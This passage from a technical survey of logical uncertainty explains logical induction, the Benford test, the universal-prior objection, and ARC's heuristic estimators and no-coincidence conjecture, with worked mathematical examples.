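- Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 for any three quickly computable sequences such that, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

These conditions apply to the nth sentence in round n, however long its proof is. They also imply that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if every φₙ is a theorem, because exactly one of φₙ, ⊥ and ⊥ is then true. A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is also quickly computable, so the probability of each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent.

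Garrabrant and colleagues met these conditions with the version of Demski's prior that draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Round n of the approximation draws about 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and searches for contradictions using proofs of length up to 2ⁿ.

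Drawing programs at random helps because one short program can list infinitely many theorems. If a 20-bit program lists φ₁, φ₂, …, each draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing that program, and round 25 has about 33 million draws. The chance that none of them produces it is about 1 in 80 trillion. Since the program's list contains only theorems, it never conflicts with a consistent list. Once the search is deep enough to reject nearly all the inconsistent lists that might block this one, nearly every run includes φₙ.

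### The modified prior and noisy data

This version of the prior seems to be bad at learning frequencies. Suppose the truth of S(1), S(2), S(3), … follows the flips of a biased coin that lands on "true" 30% of the time. After many flips, the prior should give the next S(n) a probability of about 0.3. The following argument suggests that it does not:

1. A program that states the result of every flip survives only if it gets them all right. The combined weight of the survivors shrinks by a factor of about 2^0.88 per flip, so after 100 flips it is roughly 2^−88.
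2. Other programs say nothing about the first 100 flips and start with flip 101. None of the earlier results can contradict them. They only have to specify the number 101, which takes perhaps 14 bits, so their combined weight is roughly 2^−14, apart from a constant factor.
3. These silent programs therefore dominate the prediction for flip 101. The earlier flips have not weeded out any of them, so there is no reason for their predictions to average 0.3.

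The argument has a gap, because programs that state some of the flips and skip others might make the prior work after all. This seems unlikely, since a program can't learn from a flip without risking a prediction about it, and every such risk reduces its weight. Demski's original prior probably has the same problem. Garrabrant and colleagues also conceded that inductive coherence gave them no reason to expect a probability of 10% for the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7.

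### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* addresses frequencies directly by asking what probability to give the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" when there is too little time to calculate the number. Each added arrow gives a faster-growing operation. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑³3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and people will probably never know its first digit.

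All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow *Benford's law*. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so 1 comes first with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the *Benford test* if its probabilities for these sentences tend to log₁₀ 2. The test assumes that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 also follow the law, and that no quick calculation predicts their first digits better.

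A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also defined a general version, which covers every easily recognised class of sentences that looks random with some frequency p. A class looks random in this sense if, whenever a quick program of K bits picks out members of it, the share of true sentences among the first m picked differs from p by at most a constant times K√(log log m)/√m, which is about as far as real coin flips would stray.

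Their algorithm passes the general test by looking for a suitable reference class. To judge a candidate probability P for a sentence, it treats every short, quick program Y that accepts the sentence as a possible objection to P, and answers each objection with another class X that contains the sentence. An answer is good if X is simple and if, among the sentences in both X and Y that the algorithm has had time to settle, the share of true ones is close to P. The algorithm chooses the P for which the hardest objection to answer has the best answer. A given gap between the share and P counts about eight times as much with 10,000 settled sentences as with 100.

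The Benford algorithm isn't designed to be coherent, even in the limit, and it's hard to see how to combine it with the modified prior. The prior preserves logical relations because it accepts or rejects whole lists of sentences, but for the same reason it fails on noisy data. The Benford algorithm learns only from settled sentences, so a logical relation between two open ones has no effect on it. Delay is also a problem, because a reasoner may have to assign probabilities to a billion other sentences before it finds out whether one is true. MIRI announced *Inductive Coherence* together with a companion paper about learning when such delays are unbounded.

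### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* combines the two abilities by having many small programs bet against a shared set of probabilities. The setup has these parts:

- A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a growing finite set of sentences each day. For example, on day n it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* is a computable list of prices for each day. The price Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n, and a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
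- A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n.
- A *plausible world* on day n is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published so far true.

A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its cash and shares, in the worlds that are plausible at the time, never falls below some fixed limit but rises without bound. For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader's worst possible loss is about $10, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

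A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument by considering only bets that an efficient program can find and by allowing the reasoner to lose some money. As in Hacking's proposal, a case counts as possible until someone rules it out.

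### A trader that corrects a sum

We can use the earlier program f, which outputs 0, 1 or 2, to see how the criterion enforces a logical relation. On day n, the trader looks at the prices of "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) = 2". One share of each makes a bundle, which will be worth exactly $1 once the deductive process shows that exactly one of the three is true.

Let s be the sum of the prices. If s is 0.95 or more, the trader buys nothing. If s is 0.90 or less, it buys as much as its limit allows. In between, it buys (0.95 − s)/0.05 of that amount. The limit is one bundle, minus whatever the trader has already bought that the deductive process has not yet settled.

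| Day | Prices | Sum | Bundles bought | Cost | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.85 | 1 | $0.85 | $0.15 |
| 11 | 0.30, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.89 | 0, because the first is open | – | – |
| 1,000, after the first settles | 0.31, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.6 | $0.552 | $0.048 |
| 30,000, after the second settles | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.96 | 0 | – | – |

The limit ensures that the trader is never down by more than 95 cents. An open bundle is worth nothing in some plausible worlds, where all three sentences are false. Without the limit, the trader might keep buying bundles while waiting for proofs, and its possible losses would have no bound. To keep its running time polynomial, the trader spends only a limited time each day checking which bundles have settled and treats the rest as open.

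Suppose the sum were at or below 0.90 on infinitely many days. Every bundle settles eventually, so the trader could keep buying more and gain at least 5 cents on each, without ever knowing which output is correct. Its total gain would be unbounded, so the market would fail the criterion. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, and a similar one, with a trader that sells bundles, works for any threshold above 1. In a logical inductor, the sum on day n therefore tends to 1.

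### Finding the prices

No market could meet the criterion if traders could react to prices in sudden jumps. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. A trader whose trades change continuously with the price must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells. In a logical inductor, the price of such a sentence settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

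Garrabrant and colleagues built a logical inductor for any deductive process as follows:

1. List all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that runs out of time makes no trade.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b dollars. Scale down its trades so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. On day n, add up the trades of the first n traders. Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
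4. Find prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Step 4 uses *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*, which guarantees that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved. Here a point of the cube is a list of prices. The map adds to each price the number of shares that the combined trader buys at those prices, counting sales as negative, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the map leaves a price unchanged, the combined trader either trades no shares of that sentence, buys at $1, or sells at $0, and it can't profit in any of these cases.

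Suppose only two traders trade shares of φ. At price p, one buys 2 × (0.9 − p) shares and the other buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their orders add up to 0 at p = 0.7, where the first buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4. This price is closer to 0.9 than to 0.3 because the first trader trades twice as many shares for the same difference in price.

The combined trader can gain up to 2⁻ⁿ on day n, which allows the prices to be rounded to fractions and still keeps its total gains below $1. If trader k exploited the market while staying within a budget of b, the combined trader would receive a fraction 2^(−k−b) of trader k's unlimited gains. All the other copies together can lose at most $2, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

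### What follows from the criterion

Every logical inductor over PA has the following properties, assuming that PA is consistent:

- *Coherence in the limit.* The price of each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent over PA.
- *Provability induction.* If an efficient program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. If it lists refutable sentences instead, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 0.
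- *Learned frequencies.* Suppose an efficient program can list the sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, each of which PA proves or refutes, and they are pseudorandom with frequency p. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

Prices converge because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. If a price kept swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, as in Demski's trolling example, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

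Provability induction concerns theorems whose proofs may take far too long to find. PA might have no proof that f outputs 0, 1 or 2 on *every* input, but for each input it has a proof that follows the program's run. A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the nth such sentence by day n, even if the run takes 2ⁿ days or much longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones before checking them.

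Here, "pseudorandom" means that every efficient rule for selecting infinitely many of the sentences, including rules that react continuously to the prices, picks true ones with a limiting frequency of p. For example, let φₙ be the statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows too fast with n for anyone to calculate the digit in time. If no efficient rule predicts these digits, the price tends to 0.1. If the Benford sentences are equally hard to predict, their price tends to 0.301.

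A stronger version of the theorem covers correlated sentences. Suppose the first sentence depends on the parity of one hard digit, the next ten all depend on the parity of another, the next hundred on a third, and so on. The overall share of true sentences may never settle, because each new group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. The stronger theorem uses only rules that put a bounded amount of weight on new sentences while the results of earlier ones are pending. If the parities are unpredictable, the price still tends to 1/2, although a billion sentences priced at 1/2 may all turn out to be true.

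Logical inductors learn many other relations in the same way. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices come to add up to 3, even while it is unclear which three are true. Among sentences priced at about 80%, the share that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges.

A logical inductor over PA assigns a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that PA neither proves nor disproves. "PA is consistent" is such a sentence, so its price does not tend to 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" does tend to 1. Prices can therefore approach 1 for larger and larger blocks of instances without approaching 1 for the general statement. A logical inductor fails the Gaifman condition, as any computable approximation to a coherent assignment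 over PA must.

### What the theorems leave out

Provability induction means that for any tolerance, such as 0.01, there is a day N after which Pₙ(φₙ) is always above 0.99. It says nothing about how large N is. For the price of a single theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no useful general bound can exist. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and tolerance ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then find out whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

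1. One looks for a proof of φ. If φ is a theorem, this search eventually succeeds.
2. The other looks for a tolerance ε and a later day than the program allows on which the price is still 1 − ε or less. If φ is not a theorem, its price tends to something below 1, so this search eventually succeeds.

Exactly one of the searches would succeed, so we could decide which sentences are theorems of PA, and no program can do that.

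The criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day either. If we take a logical inductor and set every price to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, and the same is true for changes on any finite number of days. So the criterion doesn't determine what probability someone should give Goldbach's conjecture today, which weakens the claim that it describes how a limited reasoner should think. The criterion does improve on the convergence of Demski's earlier approximation, because it covers the nth sentence on day n and not only what happens to each sentence eventually.

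The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying possible lists of fractions until one works. With only 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^100 lists, and the algorithm has to check each one against up to 2^50 worlds. The weights slow down learning as well. The hundredth trader's copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 2^−101, so its money would have to double about a hundred times to match the initial weight of the first trader's $1 copy. Using only linear-time traders would make the algorithm faster, but its prices would then reflect fewer patterns.

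### One criterion, many small corrections

Logical induction is top-down because it starts with a condition on an infinite table of prices, and that condition was chosen for its consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They built only two of these into the algorithm, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then derived ten others.

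The algorithm enforces this global condition through local corrections. Each trader may use only one relation between prices, such as that φ and "not not φ" should have the same price or that three particular prices should sum to 1. It gains influence by making money whenever the prices violate its relation, and it doesn't have to estimate which sentences are true. In an ordinary ensemble of experts, by contrast, each expert has to predict the data. The deductive process supplies only facts such as "sentence 8,517 is false" and "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true". All other information about arithmetic in the prices comes from traders that bet on profitable patterns.

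This arrangement explains why a computer can meet the criterion but can't achieve full coherence. Coherence requires every relation to hold at once, including those that no one has found. The criterion requires only that any relation an efficient program can exploit eventually stops being profitable. Christiano's optimisation also replaces coherence with checks that take little computation, but its designer has to choose them in advance.

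A bottom-up theorist can still object to the weights, because they depend on the order in which the traders are listed, and nothing the reasoner knows supports one order over another. Steiner's objection to length weights is the same. The objection matters less in the limit, because every order leads to a logical inductor, but a different order can produce quite different prices for as long as anyone is likely to run the algorithm.

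### Would a universal prior do the same?

An objection from the opposite direction is that this machinery may be unnecessary. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) returned to an idea that Demski had passed over, which was to apply Solomonoff's prior directly to the truth values of numbered sentences. A program searches for proofs in PA, from the shortest up. When it proves sentence number N, it conditions the prior on the Nth bit being 1, and when it refutes the sentence, it conditions the prior on that bit being 0. This updates the prior's predictions for all the other bits.

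The prior has no arithmetic built in, but cousin_it expected it to pick up every computable regularity in the bits. For example, if the even-numbered bits were always 1 and the odd-numbered ones unpredictable, the probability it gave to a 1 at each even position would soon approach 1. It would also learn that B is true whenever A and "A implies B" are, and would predict sentences long before the proof search settled them. Approximations to the prior converge at an uncomputable rate, but cousin_it pointed out that the same is true of logical inductors. cousin_it saw no value in sensible probabilities for sentences that PA can't settle, so the post didn't try to provide them.

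Vanessa Kosoy replied that the argument contained an error, and cousin_it retracted the post, conceding that the claim about picking up every regularity was unproved. Solomonoff's usual guarantee applies when the whole sequence comes from a computable source, which is not true of the truths of arithmetic.

*Logical Induction* shows why this matters for the universal prior, which a program can approximate from below with estimates that only ever rise. If the prior gave positive probability to the complete consistent extensions of PA, a program could use it to produce one of them with positive probability, which is impossible. The probability that all the results of the proof search are true must therefore shrink towards 0 as the search goes on. Conditioning on evidence whose probability tends to 0 can give bad predictions, although it doesn't have to.

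Logical inductors avoid this problem. A logical inductor that starts without the axioms of PA gives a positive limiting probability to all of them being true together. It also predicts sequences of bits at least as well as the universal prior M, up to a constant factor. If we represent the bits by new symbols that the axioms don't mention, there is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every finite string σ, where P∞ is the limit of the prices. No constant C > 0 gives M(σ) > C × P∞(σ) for every σ.

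Attempts to pass the Benford test by Solomonoff's method are also evidence against the simpler proposal. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a similar strategy that passes a weak version of the test, in which the algorithm may assume that only its answers to the Benford sentences will count. Extending the strategy to the full test failed, which the paper describes as surprising. In the full test, a hypothesis also gains or loses weight through its predictions about every other sentence, whereas a trader that understands only Benford's law can bet on the Benford sentences and ignore the rest.

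Part of the objection remains valid, because nobody in that exchange proved that the universal prior would do badly on theorems, and Solomonoff's method is much simpler to state. But the theorems about logical inductors apply to prices that a program has calculated by day n. An approximation to the universal prior would need its own guarantees for its early answers.

### From prices to decisions

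A logical inductor has no mechanism for choosing which statements to focus on, and users can't direct it to concentrate on one, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The criterion also doesn't specify how an agent should act on the prices. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed action in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), without first assigning probabilities to all sentences.

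Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives one. A *hypothesis* is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and the total reward from those tests must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

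Suppose the agent can always choose between 20 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis always recommends the 20 cents and promises a reward of 20 cents. This promise is always accurate, so the second requirement allows the agent's estimate to be below 20 cents only finitely often. The agent's rewards must then average at least 20 cents, by the first requirement. If the digits are unpredictable, the tickets pay only 10 cents on average, so the agent has to take the 20 cents nearly every time.

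An auction produces such an agent. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of money. This resembles the market of traders, but the agent sees only the reward for the option it chose, so it has to keep testing. The theory also covers games between such agents, where one agent's reward depends on what another computes. As with logical induction, the guarantees concern the long run, so Savage's bettor can't use them to decide how long to calculate before a single bet on a digit of π.

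## Estimates built from arguments: heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a conjecture before anyone can prove it. For example, they can estimate how many twin primes there should be from how common primes are. A logical inductor could learn to rely on such estimates if they were repeatedly accurate, but it has no rule for judging a new estimate by the argument behind it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether such a rule exists.

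All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. Their *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess of the quantity's value. Like a proof checker, it uses only the arguments it is given, but it doesn't need a complete proof to produce a result. It always outputs a number, and revises it as people add arguments. If the quantity is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is the probability that the sentence is true.

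The default guess comes from the *presumption of independence*. With no information about how X and Y are related, the estimator estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Any argument that shows a connection between X and Y can overturn the presumption. The approach is bottom-up because each estimate depends on the connections noticed so far.

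### Counting twin primes

A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs. (Using 1/ln 1,000,000 for every x, a shortcut that Christiano, Neyman and Xu take, gives only about 5,240.)

The two events are related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A third of all numbers are divisible by 3, but if x is a prime above 3, x + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time. The chance that 3 does not divide x + 2 is therefore 1/2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the corresponding factor is p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

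| Argument added | Factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
| Division by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Division by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Division by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Division by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Division by all larger primes | 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169. The final estimate is 79 too high, and an error of around 90 would be normal if twin primes were scattered at random. The first correction alone makes the estimate much worse, although the argument behind it is sound.

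The expected number of pairs grows without limit as we go beyond a million, so the same reasoning gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1. That probability accounts for chance variation but not for an overlooked argument. For pairs of the form x and x + 1, assuming independence also predicts about 6,250 pairs below a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A Bayesian who had given probability 1 to infinitely many pairs could never lower it after learning this, but an estimator recalculates from its arguments each time, so its estimate can drop from 1 to 0.

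Christiano, Neyman and Xu also work through Fermat's Last Theorem. Treating fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers as unrelated gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. If a is the larger of a and b, the size of the numbers rules out any a below 6. Checking that a = 6 also gives no solution lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by 2 or 3 gives another solution, so many of the possible solutions are repeats, and allowing for that lowers it to 1.4%. Correcting for how the powers are spread out and for their remainders when divided by 5 raises the estimate to 2.2%.

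For cubes, the method wrongly predicts infinitely many solutions, as Tao's model of the whole numbers does. It predicts about three among numbers up to a million, but a search finds none. This is because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. That argument was hard to find, and the estimate stays wrong until someone gives the argument to the estimator.

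Assuming independence gives Goldbach's conjecture a high probability. An even number near one million would be expected to have more than 2,600 representations as a sum of two primes, so the chance that it has none is below e^−2,600. This chance shrinks so fast for larger numbers that the total over all of them is negligible. By contrast, Steiner's maximum-entropy robot assigned the conjecture a lower probability with every unchecked instance it derived.

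### What an estimator should satisfy

Write G(X | Π) for the estimate of X given a set of arguments Π. Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- *Linearity*: G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π), for any constants a and b.
- *Respect for proofs*: a proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
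- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π), unless Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

The last two are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason". Linearity and respect for proofs imply that two quantities get the same estimate once the estimator has a proof that they are equal. For sentences, this gives the coherence rule P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), but only once the estimator has an argument for that relation.

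A simple estimator that takes the midpoint between the best proven bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Let A and B be two bits that nobody can prove anything about. The best proven bounds on each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are 0 and 1, so the estimator assigns each product 1/2. But exactly one of the products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, not 2.

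### Propagating means and covariances

Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest starting with *circuits*, which are fixed sequences of simple operations on inputs. The task is to estimate a circuit's average output over random inputs.

A circuit takes three fair random bits, x, y and z. Let A be true if "x or y" is true and x differs from z. Let B be true if "y or z" is true and x differs from z. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B is true, which has probability P(A) + P(B) − 2 × P(A and B). Both A and B have probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the only unknown left is P(A and B).

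| Latest argument | P(A and B) | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 0.469 |
| A and B both need x to differ from z | 9/32 | 0.188 |
| "x or y" and "y or z" share y | 5/16 | 0.125 |
| If x differs from z, exactly one of them is true | 1/4 | 0.25 |

The final estimate is exact, because the circuit outputs 1 on two of the eight possible inputs. As with the twin primes, one of the earlier arguments made the estimate worse, even though it was sound.

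A person chose those arguments by hand. *Covariance propagation* does something similar automatically, for circuits that add and multiply real numbers. It goes through the circuit in order and keeps a running estimate of each quantity's mean and of each pair's covariance:

1. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and covariances add up in the same way.
2. The mean of XY is the mean of X times the mean of Y, plus the covariance of X and Y.
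3. The covariance of XY with a third quantity W is Cov(X, W) × (mean of Y) + Cov(Y, W) × (mean of X).

The first two rules are exact. The third assumes that X, Y and W have no three-way interaction beyond what their pairs account for. This holds if they follow a joint normal distribution, which is the maximum-entropy distribution with those covariances.

Let r and s be independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the circuit compute (r + s)(1 + s). The two factors have means 0 and 1. An estimator that tracks only means would therefore output 0. But both factors contain s, so their covariance is 1, and the second rule gives the correct average, 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

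The third rule can cause errors in longer circuits. To compute s⁶, a circuit can square s, square the result, and multiply the two. Covariance propagation gives the correct means for s² and s⁴, 1 and 3, but it estimates the mean of s⁶ as 3 + 4 = 7 when the true value is 15. The missing 8 is a three-way interaction. *Cumulant propagation* extends the method to larger groups by tracking their *joint cumulants*, which measure how a group of quantities vary together beyond what smaller groups explain. It sets any cumulant it doesn't track to 0.

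Tracking every group is expensive, so the arguments can tell the algorithm which ones matter. This is where it breaks down. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the arguments establish that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If nobody mentions X and Z, the algorithm assumes that their covariance is 0, and its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

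A square can't have a negative average, so the algorithm doesn't respect proofs, although it has the other five properties. Maximum entropy repairs this case well by filling the gap with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For larger groups, the authors knew of no repair that a computer could carry out quickly, and sometimes no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Replacing negative answers with 0 would discard everything the arguments had contributed and could break linearity.

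### Errors that cannot be predicted

Neyman later found an algorithm for circuits of bits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. It lists the constraints these properties place on the estimates and finds numbers that satisfy them. But its estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument, so the two properties are too weak to single out a reasonable estimator.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its main example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90.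 After all twenty proofs the estimate reaches the true value, 78, but beforehand there was no reason to expect it to fall rather than rise.

They state the principle as two conditions:

- *Iterated estimation*: G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π contains all the arguments in Π′ and perhaps more.
- *Error orthogonality*: G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π contains all the arguments in Π₁ and Π₂.

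The first condition requires the estimator's present estimate to equal its estimate of what it will output once it has more arguments. Before it is given any proofs, it should estimate that its output after the proof for √101 will be 90. The second condition requires the error in an estimate of Y to be uncorrelated with any estimate of X that uses only arguments already used in estimating Y. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

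Both conditions are about G's estimates of its own output, which causes two difficulties. First, a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by making G recognise questions about itself and copy out the required answer, without improving any of its other estimates. Second, even the simplest equation that follows from the conditions contains all of G's code, so the conditions are little help to someone still designing G.

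Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a criterion called *accuracy*, which requires that, over a specified distribution of problems, an estimator's errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with chosen predictors. Ordinary linear regression has this property. But they proved that using regression to combine even two simple estimates exactly can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle.

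Accuracy also conflicts with sensible ways of combining arguments. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. An estimate that uses only the total of the entries gives 12.5. Using the row totals gives 10.5, and using the column totals gives 12. Treating these as independent corrections to the first estimate gives 12.5 × (10.5/12.5) × (12/12.5) = 10.08, which is very close to the true value. This rule never gives a negative answer for a table without negative entries, but it isn't accurate in the technical sense. The regression is accurate, but it gives a negative permanent for some tables of 0s and 1s. Accuracy was abandoned as a requirement, and the right form of the principle was left open.

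### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this work assumes that striking mathematical facts have explanations that an estimator could use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed as a general principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that, up to most limits, more primes leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so if primes and their powers together are split evenly between the two remainders, more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3.

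Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Reversible means that different inputs give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If a circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so the probability that none did would be only about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, that is roughly 1 in 10^445.

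Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that:

- every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the program accept it;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

Without the 1% leeway, the program would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle has no solution there is a short proof that it has none. Most experts think that claim is false. The leeway allows the advice to be a heuristic argument. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. Pointing this out raises the estimated chance of the coincidence from e^(−2^n) to about 1/e,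 so the program should accept, even though the circuit may well lack the property.

A program that only tested random inputs would almost never see a match when n is large, whether or not one existed. An earlier draft of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, failed because testing a few inputs was enough.

Anyone who looks at enough patterns will find coincidences, so it isn't clear which ones should count as surprising. Hilton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests using the length of a coincidence's description. About 1,000 possibilities can be specified in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur without any explanation.

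The theoretical results on the conjecture are conditional or indirect. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form implies much stronger ones. Another theorem identifies which wide, randomly initialised neural networks have nearly independent outputs, so these networks could replace the random circuits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that, if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by luck. A refutation would matter more to ARC, which has said it might then change its research direction.

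### Competing with random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a circuit's average output is to run it on random inputs. This relies on no presumption that a later argument could overturn, but it needs about 2^256 runs to distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, and it doesn't explain why the average is what it is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator that works only from a quantity's definition. Suppose a sum has 2^256 terms and someone shows that 1,000 randomly chosen ones all equal 7. Sampling suggests that nearly all the others do too, but their estimator would change only its estimates for those 1,000 terms. It therefore would not learn from instances, which most of the earlier proposals were designed to do.

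Since 2025, ARC has aimed to outperform random sampling, as Neyman (2025) explains in *Competing with sampling*. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that analyses the structure of the problem can estimate at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) confirms one case of it, in which cumulant propagation outperforms sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, a basic kind of neural network) with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods competitive with sampling for random permanents and for counting the solutions of random logic puzzles.

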